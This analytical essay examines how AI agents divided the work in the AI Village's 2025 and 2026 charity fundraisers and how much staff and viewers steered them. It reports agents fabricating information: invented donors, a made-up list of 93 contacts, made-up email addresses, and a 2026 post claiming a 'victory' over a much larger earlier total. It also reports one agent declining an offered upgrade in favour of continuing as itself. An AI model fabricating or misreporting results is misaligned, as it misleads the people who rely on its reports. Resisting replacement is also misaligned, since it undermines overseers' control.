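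Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world where they could leave written records. Records helped the group only when other agents read and reworked them, no matter how many were written.

During the 2026 fundraiser, *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, by gemini-3-1-pro, announced that the agents had raised $235 for Doctors Without Borders, beating the previous year's total by $3. AI Digest had published the real 2025 total, and the agents' own history contained it. Tekofsky notes that viewers were no longer in the chat to help them.

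Kozobarich's account is based on watching the agents and gives no counts. Some agents clearly do read the records. Claude Fable 5.1 went through about 350,000 logged events for its study, and AI Digest credits it with settling an authorship dispute by checking the files' history. But its goal was to write a research paper, and it had chosen the Village as its subject, so it needed to read the records.

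The same study suggests that editing the agents' standing prompt influences them more than sending reminders. The Village had sent 1,574 automated reminders in the chat, with no lasting effect. One edit to the prompt raised the use of one kind of comment from 0% to 78% in three days. The prompt is the only text that every agent receives before every action, whereas a shared document helps only the agents that open it.

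## How far did human viewers decide who did what?

Viewers seldom decided which agent did which part of the fundraising. They gave agents extra tasks, some of them useful, but an agent usually went back to the job it already had. The staff had much more influence, because they could tell an agent to stop or could replace it with another model. Viewers mainly contributed money, since they seem to have made most of the donations.

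### Staff and viewers in the same chat

The chat did not distinguish staff from viewers, and the agents' profiles mention only "users", who could be anyone, and "Zak", with no surname or job. Zak was Zak Miller, one of the organizers, so the coaching that Claude 3.5 Sonnet received came from staff, not the audience.

Viewers appear under names such as GrandPorpoise and ConvincingLark, which the website probably assigned. Sometimes a request appears in a profile without the name of the person who made it. For example, AI Digest says o1 wrote a small program called quickbrowse.sh "when asked", and either a viewer or a staff member could have asked.

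Few cases have an exact date, but the days on which agents joined and left narrow down most of the others.

| Date in 2025 | Who | What they did | Effect on the division of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Staff | Told GPT-4o to stop using its computer | Took one agent off computer work for a time |
| By about 9 April | Viewer | Suggested a profile picture | None |
| By about 14 April | Staff | Advised GPT-4o to close unused tabs | Gave GPT-4o a lasting chore |
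| By 15 April | Viewer | Got GPT-4o to try downloading a Pokémon emulator | None |
| By 24 April | Staff | Coached Claude 3.5 Sonnet on sharing documents | Helped it continue a job it already had |
| By 24 April | Viewer | Asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it wanted an upgrade | None |
| 15, 16 and 24 April | Staff | Replaced three agents | Ended three agents' work and brought in new specialties |
| After 15 April | Staff | Prompted GPT-4.1 to go to sleep | Took one agent off the work for a time |
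| After 24 April | Viewer | Got Gemini 2.5 Pro to tutor math in Spanish | None |

Staff caused every change to the division of labor described in this section. But these are only the cases someone thought worth recording. AI Digest's profiles count the requests agents made of each other but not the requests people made of agents, so viewers may have reassigned work in ways no published account mentions.

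### Suggestions and practical help

The profile picture is the best example of a viewer's suggestion that served the goal. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*, a short news report on the first week, adds that the Claude agent made several pictures and let viewers vote for their favorite. Viewers supplied the idea and made the final choice, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already ran the Twitter account, still did the work. Making images with ChatGPT later became o3's main job, but there is no sign that the viewer's idea led to this, and o3 joined at least a week after it.

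Viewers came closest to changing who did an important job when they urged Claude 3.5 Sonnet to tick the "I'm not a robot" box. If it had passed that check, it might have opened the donation page before Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

Miller's coaching got Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Google's sharing window. If the agent hadn't been able to share its documents, it might eventually have stopped writing them, so the coaching may have kept it in a job that the staff came to think was a poor use of time.

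The staff's instruction to GPT-4o on 2 April can't have stayed in force for long, since the agent opened 143 computer sessions before it left on 15 April. AI Digest gives no reason for the instruction. Staff questions could also go wrong, as when o1 answered Binksmith's with invented donors instead of a better plan.

Telling an agent what to type into a sharing window is far more detailed supervision than the agents get now. Binksmith wrote in 2026 that the staff typically send a message to start a goal and then one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. No such figure exists for April 2025.

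### Games, errands and an OnlyFans page

Tekofsky lists many requests that had nothing to do with charity. Viewers reminded the agents to take breaks and play Wordle, asked for a four-day Warsaw itinerary, and inspired the agents to attempt a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for adult content. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made versions of Arkanoid, a brick-breaking arcade game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos and briefly explored the connection between effective altruism and EA Sports, a video game brand with the same initials.

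A viewer's request could take over an agent's afternoon, but none of these diversions is known to have become an agent's regular job. This is probably partly because an agent was likely to forget a request by the next day if it hadn't made a note of it. The published parts of the notes by o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't mention games, travel plans or tutoring, though GPT-4o's notes do include Miller's remark about browser tabs.

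One possible exception is GPT-4o's look at Soyjak, the meme site. GPT-4o recorded it as research into smaller platforms for outreach, though it sounds like a viewer's joke. If a viewer did suggest it, GPT-4o briefly treated a prank as part of the campaign.

Half an hour spent on a game took up a quarter of an agent's working day, which hurt the campaign much more if the agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet than if it was GPT-4o. Nobody has published an estimate of the total time lost to such diversions.

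The funniest examples may also give an exaggerated impression. Tekofsky writes that the agents "mostly stayed on target" but were often easily distracted by user requests. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that many people came to make mischief, but those who stayed and wrote most of the messages were usually helpful. Both descriptions could be accurate if many visitors each made one silly request and a smaller group of regulars gave most of the advice.

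### How the agents responded to requests

GPT-4o tried almost anything viewers asked. It set out to write a "Hello, World!" program, the traditional first exercise in programming, and tried to download the Pokémon emulator at a troll's request. When GrandPorpoise asked whether it spoke Spanish, it replied in Spanish and offered to help. It was just as quick to obey the staff. Its willingness probably did the campaign little harm, because it had trouble finishing its fundraising tasks too.

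Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective. It turned down requests to play Arkanoid and to write controversial tweets. The cat videos contradict AI Digest's machine-written profile, which describes the agent as "always redirecting to the mission". It may have taken up the question about EA Sports because that sounded like a question about charity, but this can't explain the cat videos. Perhaps the wording mattered, or what the agent was doing when the request arrived.

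An agent's resistance to distraction was a poor guide to how useful it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play Arkanoid, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet made Arkanoid games and still achieved far more for the campaign. The two requests differed slightly, since one agent was asked to play and the other to program, and language models are good at programming.

The agents' training may explain why they were all so easy to divert. Binksmith pointed out to The Cognitive Revolution that developers had tuned these models mainly for conversations between one user and one assistant. In such a conversation, the assistant's job is normally to do what the user last asked. In the Village, a message from a stranger looked much like one from the person who had set the goal, and an agent that ignored unfamiliar people might have missed an instruction from the staff.

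Claude Opus 4, which joined later, on 23 May, partly solved this problem by keeping a list in its notes of which people in the chat were helpful and which it shouldn't trust. There is no record of an agent doing this during the fundraiser.

#### The upgrade that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined

Sometime before 24 April, a viewer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it wanted to be upgraded. According to its profile, the upgrade would have been to Claude 3.7, which was already working alongside it. The agent replied, "I'm comfortable continuing as Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and pointed to the team's good working relationships and its own contributions. In Tekofsky's version, it also promised to do better and grow as a person. The profile may quote only part of the answer, or the agent may have answered more than once.

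The viewer could not carry out the offer, and the refusal did not bind the staff, who replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24 April. The agent evidently knew about the change by 23 April, when it was making its last checks "before transition".

This decision affected the division of labor more than any known viewer request, because it removed the agent that did most of the campaign's document writing and donation checking. The staff chose the new model, but nothing in the available accounts suggests that they also assigned its job.

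### When moderation began and when the chat closed

Tekofsky mentions the OnlyFans page, admits that not all the visitors were friends, and then says that AI Digest added moderation to the chat "a little earlier than originally planned". Improper requests probably hurried the decision. Tekofsky gives no date, but moderation must have started by the time the recap appeared, soon after the second goal began on 16 May. It seems to have been automatic, and nobody has published its rules.

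Moderation could not have stopped viewers from distracting the agents, because a filter that blocks offensive messages would let through a polite request for help with math homework. Trolls also remained active after moderation started. During the merchandise competition that began on 26 June, agents fell for a campaign about surging "squirrel stocks", according to AI Digest's timeline.

AI Digest later closed the chat to the public altogether, but its accounts differ on when. In a review of 2025, Tekofsky dates the closure to midway through the merchandise competition and describes July to September as a period with no humans in the chat. The competition ran from 26 June to 15 July according to the timeline, so midway would be about 5 July. Binksmith writes that viewers could send messages from April to August.

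It seems more likely that the chat closed to viewers in early July, because Tekofsky ties the closure to a particular event, while Binksmith gives only a range of months. The timeline mentions a human who found a working link for the agents during their holiday of 13 to 15 August, but that person may have been a staff member, since staff kept writing in the chat after it closed to viewers.

The reason Binksmith gives for closing the chat would fit August somewhat better than early July. He writes that more capable models could soon act independently, and that the staff wanted to see what they would do by themselves. GPT-5 and two other new models joined on 18 August. In early July, three of the four agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had worked on the fundraiser. At least one agent still needed help then, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was struggling so badly with its computer that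 it never managed to list a product in the competition.

Both possible dates for the closure are well after the fundraiser ended on 9 May, so viewers could write to the agents throughout the campaign. Their messages were moderated for part of that time.

### Viewers as donors

Digital Watch reported early on that the agents had collected $257 within a week, mostly from people watching the experiment. A year later, Tekofsky said that viewers gave most of the money in the whole campaign, but neither source gives a count. When AI Digest published its recap in 2025, the staff hadn't asked donors why they gave.

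Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes of 23 April offer some independent support. Two of the four donors they list for Malaria Consortium, ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, have names that join an adjective to an animal, like those of the viewers in the chat. The notes also mark ImaginativeLocust's gift as anonymous. Perhaps this donor gave anonymously on JustGiving and then mentioned the gift in the chat, which would explain how the agent knew the name.

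A third donor on the list congratulated the agents. Only the fourth, who gave $40, left no sign of interest in them. The other three gave about $213 of the $253 that the page had raised by then. The congratulations are weaker evidence than the names, because anyone who read the Malaria page could have congratulated the agents.

The notes don't include the names of the 16 people who had given to Helen Keller International by that date, and its page raised three-quarters of the final total. According to AI Digest, ConvincingLark made the matching offer in o1's notes. So at least one more person in the chat seems to have been willing to give, though there is no sign that the money arrived.

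#### Who found the donors?

If most donors were viewers, AI Digest did much of the work of finding them. It had about 15,000 mailing list subscribers in June 2025, according to its funding appeal. Its Twitter account had grown from about 800 followers to about 3,800 in two and a half months, largely because of the Village and an unrelated article. The agents' own account had 177 followers on 23 April. The technology news site TechCrunch also covered the Village, but probably not because of the agents' press release, since TechCrunch had approached AI Digest.

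The total still depended partly on the agents, who chose the charities, opened the donation pages, and gave viewers something to watch. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that people were happy to do things for the agents because they liked them, and that it was endearing to see the agents struggle toward a goal. If so, the agents' failures may also have brought in donations.

The agents and human viewers therefore raised the $1,984 together. The total shows that agents could run a campaign that an interested audience gave to, but it is poor evidence that they could find donors among strangers, which is usually the most work in fundraising. When agents ran a second fundraiser in 2026 with the chat closed to viewers, they raised $510.

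### Did the agents need the help?

Binksmith defends the open chat by arguing that the early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they "needed hand-holding to get anywhere". The fundraiser gives this view some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trouble with the sharing window and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trouble with the invented email address both ended only when a person stepped in. Without such help, the four agents might have stayed stuck on the same few problems for five weeks, and AI Digest would have learned little about how they worked together.

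The opposing view is that viewers' help makes the agents' autonomy impossible to judge. An agent that succeeds after a person suggests the idea or explains the next step has shown that it can use advice, but not that it could have succeeded alone. Viewers also distracted the agents, and an agent that failed to finish a task might otherwise have finished it. Nobody knows whether the help or the distractions had the larger effect.

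The staff accept much of this objection. They closed the chat to be confident that any strategy was the agents' "own invention", though Binksmith immediately qualifies this with "probably", since agents still read the web and receive email. An April 2025 description in the AI Village newsletter was less careful, saying in a single sentence that the models ran autonomously and that they got regular input from people.

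"Impossible" is too strong for the narrower question of who did what, because a researcher with the dataset could check whether a person's message came shortly before an agent took up each new job. The published accounts mention no human suggestion behind the choice of Helen Keller International or the plan to split the social media platforms, and the researcher could check that against the logs. But the logs could not show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have kept writing documents if Miller had never helped it share one.

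## Did dividing the work help, and what explains the pattern?

There is little evidence that the four agents raised more money together than Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have raised alone. Ability and timing together probably explain most of the division of work. Both Claudes tried the central jobs on the first day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed them and from then on held the accounts those jobs needed. The agents that joined later ran on newer models, but the main work was already taken.

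### One agent or four?

Tekofsky writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "raised most of the $2K" but doesn't explain how to credit a donation to an agent. The page that Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened took in three-quarters of the money, but that doesn't show who persuaded the donors to give.

A better test is to give one agent the same goal and no teammates. AI Digest has run "a few experiments" of this kind with Village goals, and Tekofsky reports that a single agent was typically "similarly effective to the whole village". This is the most direct evidence on whether the group helped, but Tekofsky describes the result in only one sentence. AI Digest hasn't published which goals or models it used, how many trials it ran or how it compared the results. The fundraiser may not have been one of the goals tested.

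The comparison also depends on how long the single agent ran. If it matched four agents in the same number of hours, it used about a quarter of the computing, and the three extra agents added nothing. If it ran four times as long, the group at least finished sooner. Either way, the agents did not achieve more per agent-hour by working together.

Tekofsky suggests that the best agents might do better alone because weaker ones derail them. The worst example comes from the Village's second goal, when o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and each of them lost more than eight hours to the error. No false report in the fundraiser is known to have wasted nearly as much time.

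Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Across 260 configurations, they kept the prompts, tools and computing budget constant and varied only the models' capability and how the agents coordinated. They found that collaboration can stop helping as models become more capable. The fundraiser's models were weak by 2026 standards, so they may have had more to gain from teammates than later models do. But the study used set tasks, where a larger team doesn't also attract a larger audience.

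A group without assigned roles can waste most of its members. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys long, realistic trials of AI agents, including a January 2026 experiment in which Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents build a web browser in a week. The agents began with nobody in charge, and the swarm "collapsed to 2–3 effective agents" until Lin reorganized them into a hierarchy. The browser eventually had more than a million lines of code and could display simple websites.

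The phrase could mean that two or three agents did nearly all the work, or that the whole swarm produced only as much as two or three agents would have. The fundraiser resembles the swarm on either reading, since one agent did most of the useful work and the others lost hours to waiting and duplicated work. But the swarm was far larger than the fundraiser's group of four, and a browser is much easier to divide into parts than an appeal for money. Kapoor and colleagues also describe the collapse in only a few words in a table, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

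Claude 3.7 Sonnet got some help from the group. Two teammates prepared material for its question-and-answer session on Twitter, and o1 compared charities for everyone. If Claude had worked alone, it could probably have done both jobs, and it would not have needed to share files.

Working as a group may have helped most by making the agents more fun to watch. Viewers gave most of the money, and they had come to see several agents try to work together. A single agent might have drawn a smaller audience. If so, the other agents brought in donations without doing any useful fundraising.

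### What $8.27 an hour leaves out

One critic, who concluded that human fundraisers needn't worry about AI for now, calculated that each agent raised $8.27 an hour. The critic divided $1,984 by 240 agent-hours, or four agents at 60 hours each.

AI Digest lists 66 hours of running time, which would make the figure $7.52, or about $7.80 excluding GPT-4o's pauses. The critic's number is therefore slightly high, but it has a bigger problem than the hours used.

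It leaves out what the agents cost. The staff put the cost of running the models and computers at about $3,700 a month, excluding development work. For 38 days that comes to roughly $4,600, or about $18 per agent-hour. The total is more than twice the donations, so the critic guessed correctly that the costs exceeded the amount raised. Kapoor and colleagues give a yearly cost of about $50,000 for the Village, which would be about $5,200 for the same number of days, though the Village grew during that year. The staff never presented the experiment as an efficient way to raise money.

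The rate also leaves out unpaid human help. Kapoor and colleagues, including Tekofsky, list the human role in the Village as "setup-only". That doesn't fit the fundraiser, in which staff coached agents through Google's menus and viewers pointed out their mistakes. The rate doesn't account for money that donors would have given to charity anyway, either.

The $8.27 average doesn't measure how well the agents divided the work, because an hour of GPT-4.1 repeating itself counts as much as an hour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet running the Twitter account. It also depends heavily on the audience. With twice as many viewers, the same work might have raised twice as much.

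The 2026 fundraiser shows how misleading such a rate can be. AI Digest aimed to run the newer agents for a similar number of hours, and they raised about a quarter as much. By the critic's method, they would look far worse at fundraising, although they were better at almost every part of it.

### The 2026 fundraiser

In April 2026 the Village marked its first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders. *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) lists the team as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, by the same agent, counts 12 agents. That was probably the whole Village, since many of the other agents spent the campaign in a separate chat room, playing a role-playing game. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined the fundraisers for the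 last few days.

#### Who did what

The table compares the main jobs in the two years. The 2026 column draws on the agents' posts, a machine-written summary from AI Digest and Tekofsky's comparison of the two campaigns.

| Job | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Donation page | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Twitter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 |
| Appeals on forums and blogs | Probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others |
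| Images and video | Mostly o3 | Claude Opus made a video; GPT-5.4 set up a YouTube channel |
| Posts on sites for AI agents | None | All four, Claude Opus by far the most |
| Checking and monitoring | Several agents | GPT-5.4 |

Tekofsky credits the donation page to "Opus" without a version number. It must have been Opus 4.6, because the campaign already had donors when Opus 4.7 arrived.

As in 2025, a Claude model opened the donation page, and one agent had Twitter largely to itself. GPT-5.4 didn't fall asleep like GPT-4o or repeat itself like GPT-4.1, but it had a new kind of busywork: it kept searching the Village's history to see what was going on. Tekofsky compares this to refreshing a mailbox so that nobody assigns you new tasks.

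The agents still preferred building things to finding donors. They made a campaign website with 29 pages, a trivia quiz, a memory game and guides to employers' donation-matching schemes. Kozobarich, who followed the campaign, writes that the agents put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into reaching potential donors. Their motto, "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meant that donors should check the payment route instead of trusting the agents.

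The agents again had trouble thanking donors, this time with a thank-you generator they had built. A supporter called Minuteandone complained that it felt like lying, because the messages were neither personal nor from the agents. According to AI Digest, the agents fixed the problem.

#### Why $510 doesn't show weaker agents

The campaign had raised $235 from six people by its first deadline, 10 April, and closed with $510 from 17 donors. The 2025 pages listed 26 supporters, so the number of donors fell by about a third, while the average gift fell from about $76 to $30. If the 17 donors had each given the 2025 average, the total would have been about $1,300. Smaller gifts therefore explain more of the difference in totals than the loss of donors does. A few generous viewers in 2025 could explain much of the fall in the average gift.

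Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow the agents. The public could no longer write in the chat, and by 2026 many people used AI agents at work, so watching agents raise money was less novel. If people donate because they enjoy watching, donations can fall for reasons unrelated to the agents' skill.

The rule against contacting strangers without the staff's permission also held the agents back. They were still waiting for permission to post on several sites when the total stood at $320, according to *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). A technical fault lost all the requests they made on 14 April, according to AI Digest.

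The rule made it harder to reach people, but that doesn't excuse all of the agents' choices. Most of the promotion in 2026 went to other AI agents, who have no money to give. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, which the rule did not require. The 2026 agents were much better than the 2025 agents at making things, but it is unclear whether they were better at choosing what to make.

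A fair comparison would change only the models and keep the audience, the rules and the charity the same. AI Digest changed all of these at once, and it could not have restored the novelty of the first fundraiser anyway.

### What explains who did what?

Four explanations fit at least part of the pattern. Some agents were more capable than others, and each company's models may have their own habits. Early arrivals could claim jobs and keep them through their notes. People may also have steered the agents. These causes are hard to separate because there was only one copy of each model.

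#### Ability

Ability best explains how far each agent got with what it tried. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted much the same jobs as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and usually did worse. Tekofsky judged GPT-4o the least capable of the seven, and it "consistently struggled with basic computer operations", according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o's Story*.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance on later goals makes it less likely that it was just lucky with one registration form. It remained the Village's reliable baseline for months, and AI Village's *Research Robots* reports that only newer Claude models overtook it. Better models also got more done when each agent had its own work to do. According to Tekofsky, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight matches and made eight exhibits.

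But overall ability doesn't explain why the replacements did so little of the central work. AI Digest brought in o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were more capable than the models they replaced, yet none of them took over Twitter or the donation pages. They may have been worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at using a screen. Or they may have been able to do these jobs, but other agents were already doing them.

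Kapoor and colleagues warn against ranking models on trials of this kind, because one agent's results can vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. A second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have completed JustGiving's registration on the first day. The Village would then have had two agents able to run the main page, and a different agent might have performed best.

#### Habits of a model family

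Tekofsky, who has watched more of the Village than almost anyone, believes that models from the same company share habits. Claude models led on nearly every goal of 2025, while OpenAI's models tended to end up working on spreadsheets. In the fundraiser, the two Claudes tried similar things from the first day, as we would expect if both tended to take on the central jobs and differed mainly in skill.

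Claude 3.7 Sonnet's later work also fits the idea. It took charge of recruiting volunteers when the agents ran a human-subjects experiment in September 2025. AI Village reports that the agent used a large email campaign and then a Twitter post, and that 39 people took part. It had made up most of the email addresses, just as it had made up the donor's. But it still had its earlier notes and an established Twitter account, so it may have done outreach either because Claude models tend to choose it or because it had done it before.

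The OpenAI models fit less well, since o3 and GPT-4.1 were near opposite extremes in how much they wrote and how often they directed others. Tekofsky groups OpenAI's models as "sleepers", although only GPT-4o had that problem in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran Twitter, a job we would expect a Sonnet to take if family habits decided who did what. We don't know how GPT-5.4 got the job.

A simulation with several copies of each model gives some idea of how misleading it can be to judge a model from a single copy. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns with ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used one model, from Anthropic, xAI, Google or OpenAI, and the fifth mixed all four. Every agent had an assigned role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and all the towns had the same rules against theft, violence and arson.

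| Model | Rule-breaking in its own town, % of actions | In the mixed town, % of actions | Survivors in its own town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 10 of 10 |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that rule-breaking varied with the model rather than the role. For example, in the role of risk researcher, a Claude agent broke rules in 0.07% of its actions and a Grok agent in 3.6%. But the Claude agent lived in the mixed town and the Grok agent lived among other Groks, so their neighbors may also explain the difference. Grok agents broke rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in the all-Grok town, as the table shows. That drop may have another explanation too, because the all-Grok town died out within four days and its rate covers only those days.

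The three Gemini agents in the mixed town ran on the same model but differed in role and experience. One broke rules in 7.8% of its actions, another in 3.1% and the third in 0.6%. An observer who had seen only one of them would have formed a very different view of Gemini depending on which one it was. The Village had only one copy of each of its seven models, so its observers had this problem with every model.

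The study doesn't show that mixing models makes a better team. Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived, fewer than in the Claude or Gemini towns, although the mixed town used the widest range of tools. The study measured rule-breaking and survival, not who took which job, and its published figures come from one representative run per town. For the fundraiser, it is mainly a warning against attributing one model's habits to its whole family, for example from GPT-4.1 to all GPT models.

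#### Order of arrival and memory

The original four agents received the goal at the same time, so order of arrival can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than the other three, but it can explain why no later agent caught up. When o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro joined, the campaign already had an organizer, donation pages and an active Twitter account, and both agents took on peripheral tasks.

In another AI Digest trial, in August 2025, the agents had a week to finish as many games as they could. When they had a group chat, they announced which games they were beating, and others switched to the same ones. When AI Digest repeated the goal without letting the agents share information, they "just stuck with whatever game they landed on first", Tekofsky writes. This habit of staying put would keep each agent in its job, but copying would draw agents away from theirs. Copying might be one reason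 several agents in the fundraiser tracked the same donations.

Agents can carry a habit from one goal into the next through their memory. The 2026 fundraisers had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and Tekofsky thinks this is why they aimed so much of their campaign at other AIs. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a list of online discussions to avoid, at first because the agents in them were only talking to themselves. When it condensed its notes, it turned this sensible reason into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", and from then on the new reason steered it away from those discussions.

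*TerraLingua* (2026), the controlled study of written records that Kozobarich cites, supports the idea that shared history can lead agents to divide labor. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put 20 agents at a time on a simulated grid, where the agents had to find food and could leave written notes for one another. The researchers ran each of eight sets of conditions five times and used Claude models to label what the groups did. In one condition, the agents could write notes but never see any. These groups scored lowest for division of labor, at 0.213 labels per community after an adjustment for group size, and lowest for collective memory.

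All the agents in the study ran on the same model. In most conditions they had different personalities, but in one they differed only in what had happened to them. Groups in that condition still scored higher for division of labor than groups that couldn't read notes. Agents can apparently settle into different jobs without differing in ability or coming from different companies, as long as they can read the notes others have left.

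The fundraiser's agents were somewhere between the two situations. They could all read the chat, but often couldn't open one another's documents. If *TerraLingua* is a good guide, working links would have led to more division of labor. It is less certain that this would have raised more money, because the populations that couldn't read notes lasted the longest, averaging 2,251 time steps against 1,671 in the main condition. The researchers think these agents lasted longer because they had less to process. The comparison is also limited because the study used weaker models, which had to avoid starving rather than raise money.

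#### Human direction

The staff chose the models, but nobody is known to have told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run the campaign or o3 to make pictures.

In the 2026 fundraiser, the public could no longer write in the chat, but the agents still specialized. One worked on Twitter and another was responsible for the donation page. Agents therefore don't need viewers' messages to settle into different jobs, though the messages may still have affected which jobs they chose in 2025.

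The test is only partial because people kept finding other ways to reach the agents. According to AI Digest, GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't have a YouTube channel and set one up only after Minuteandone said it could. Minuteandone also reported faulty links and suggested that the team build a game. Tekofsky urged the agents to stop just posting links and "apply all your creativity". The staff had already decided which models would raise money.

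A new run could separate some of these causes. Suppose o3 started with the original team and Claude 3.7 Sonnet joined two weeks later with empty notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet should soon take over the campaign if ability explains the pattern, but end up making images for o3 if early arrival does. Each run would cost about $4,600 at 2025 prices, and AI Digest would need several because the first result might be due to chance.
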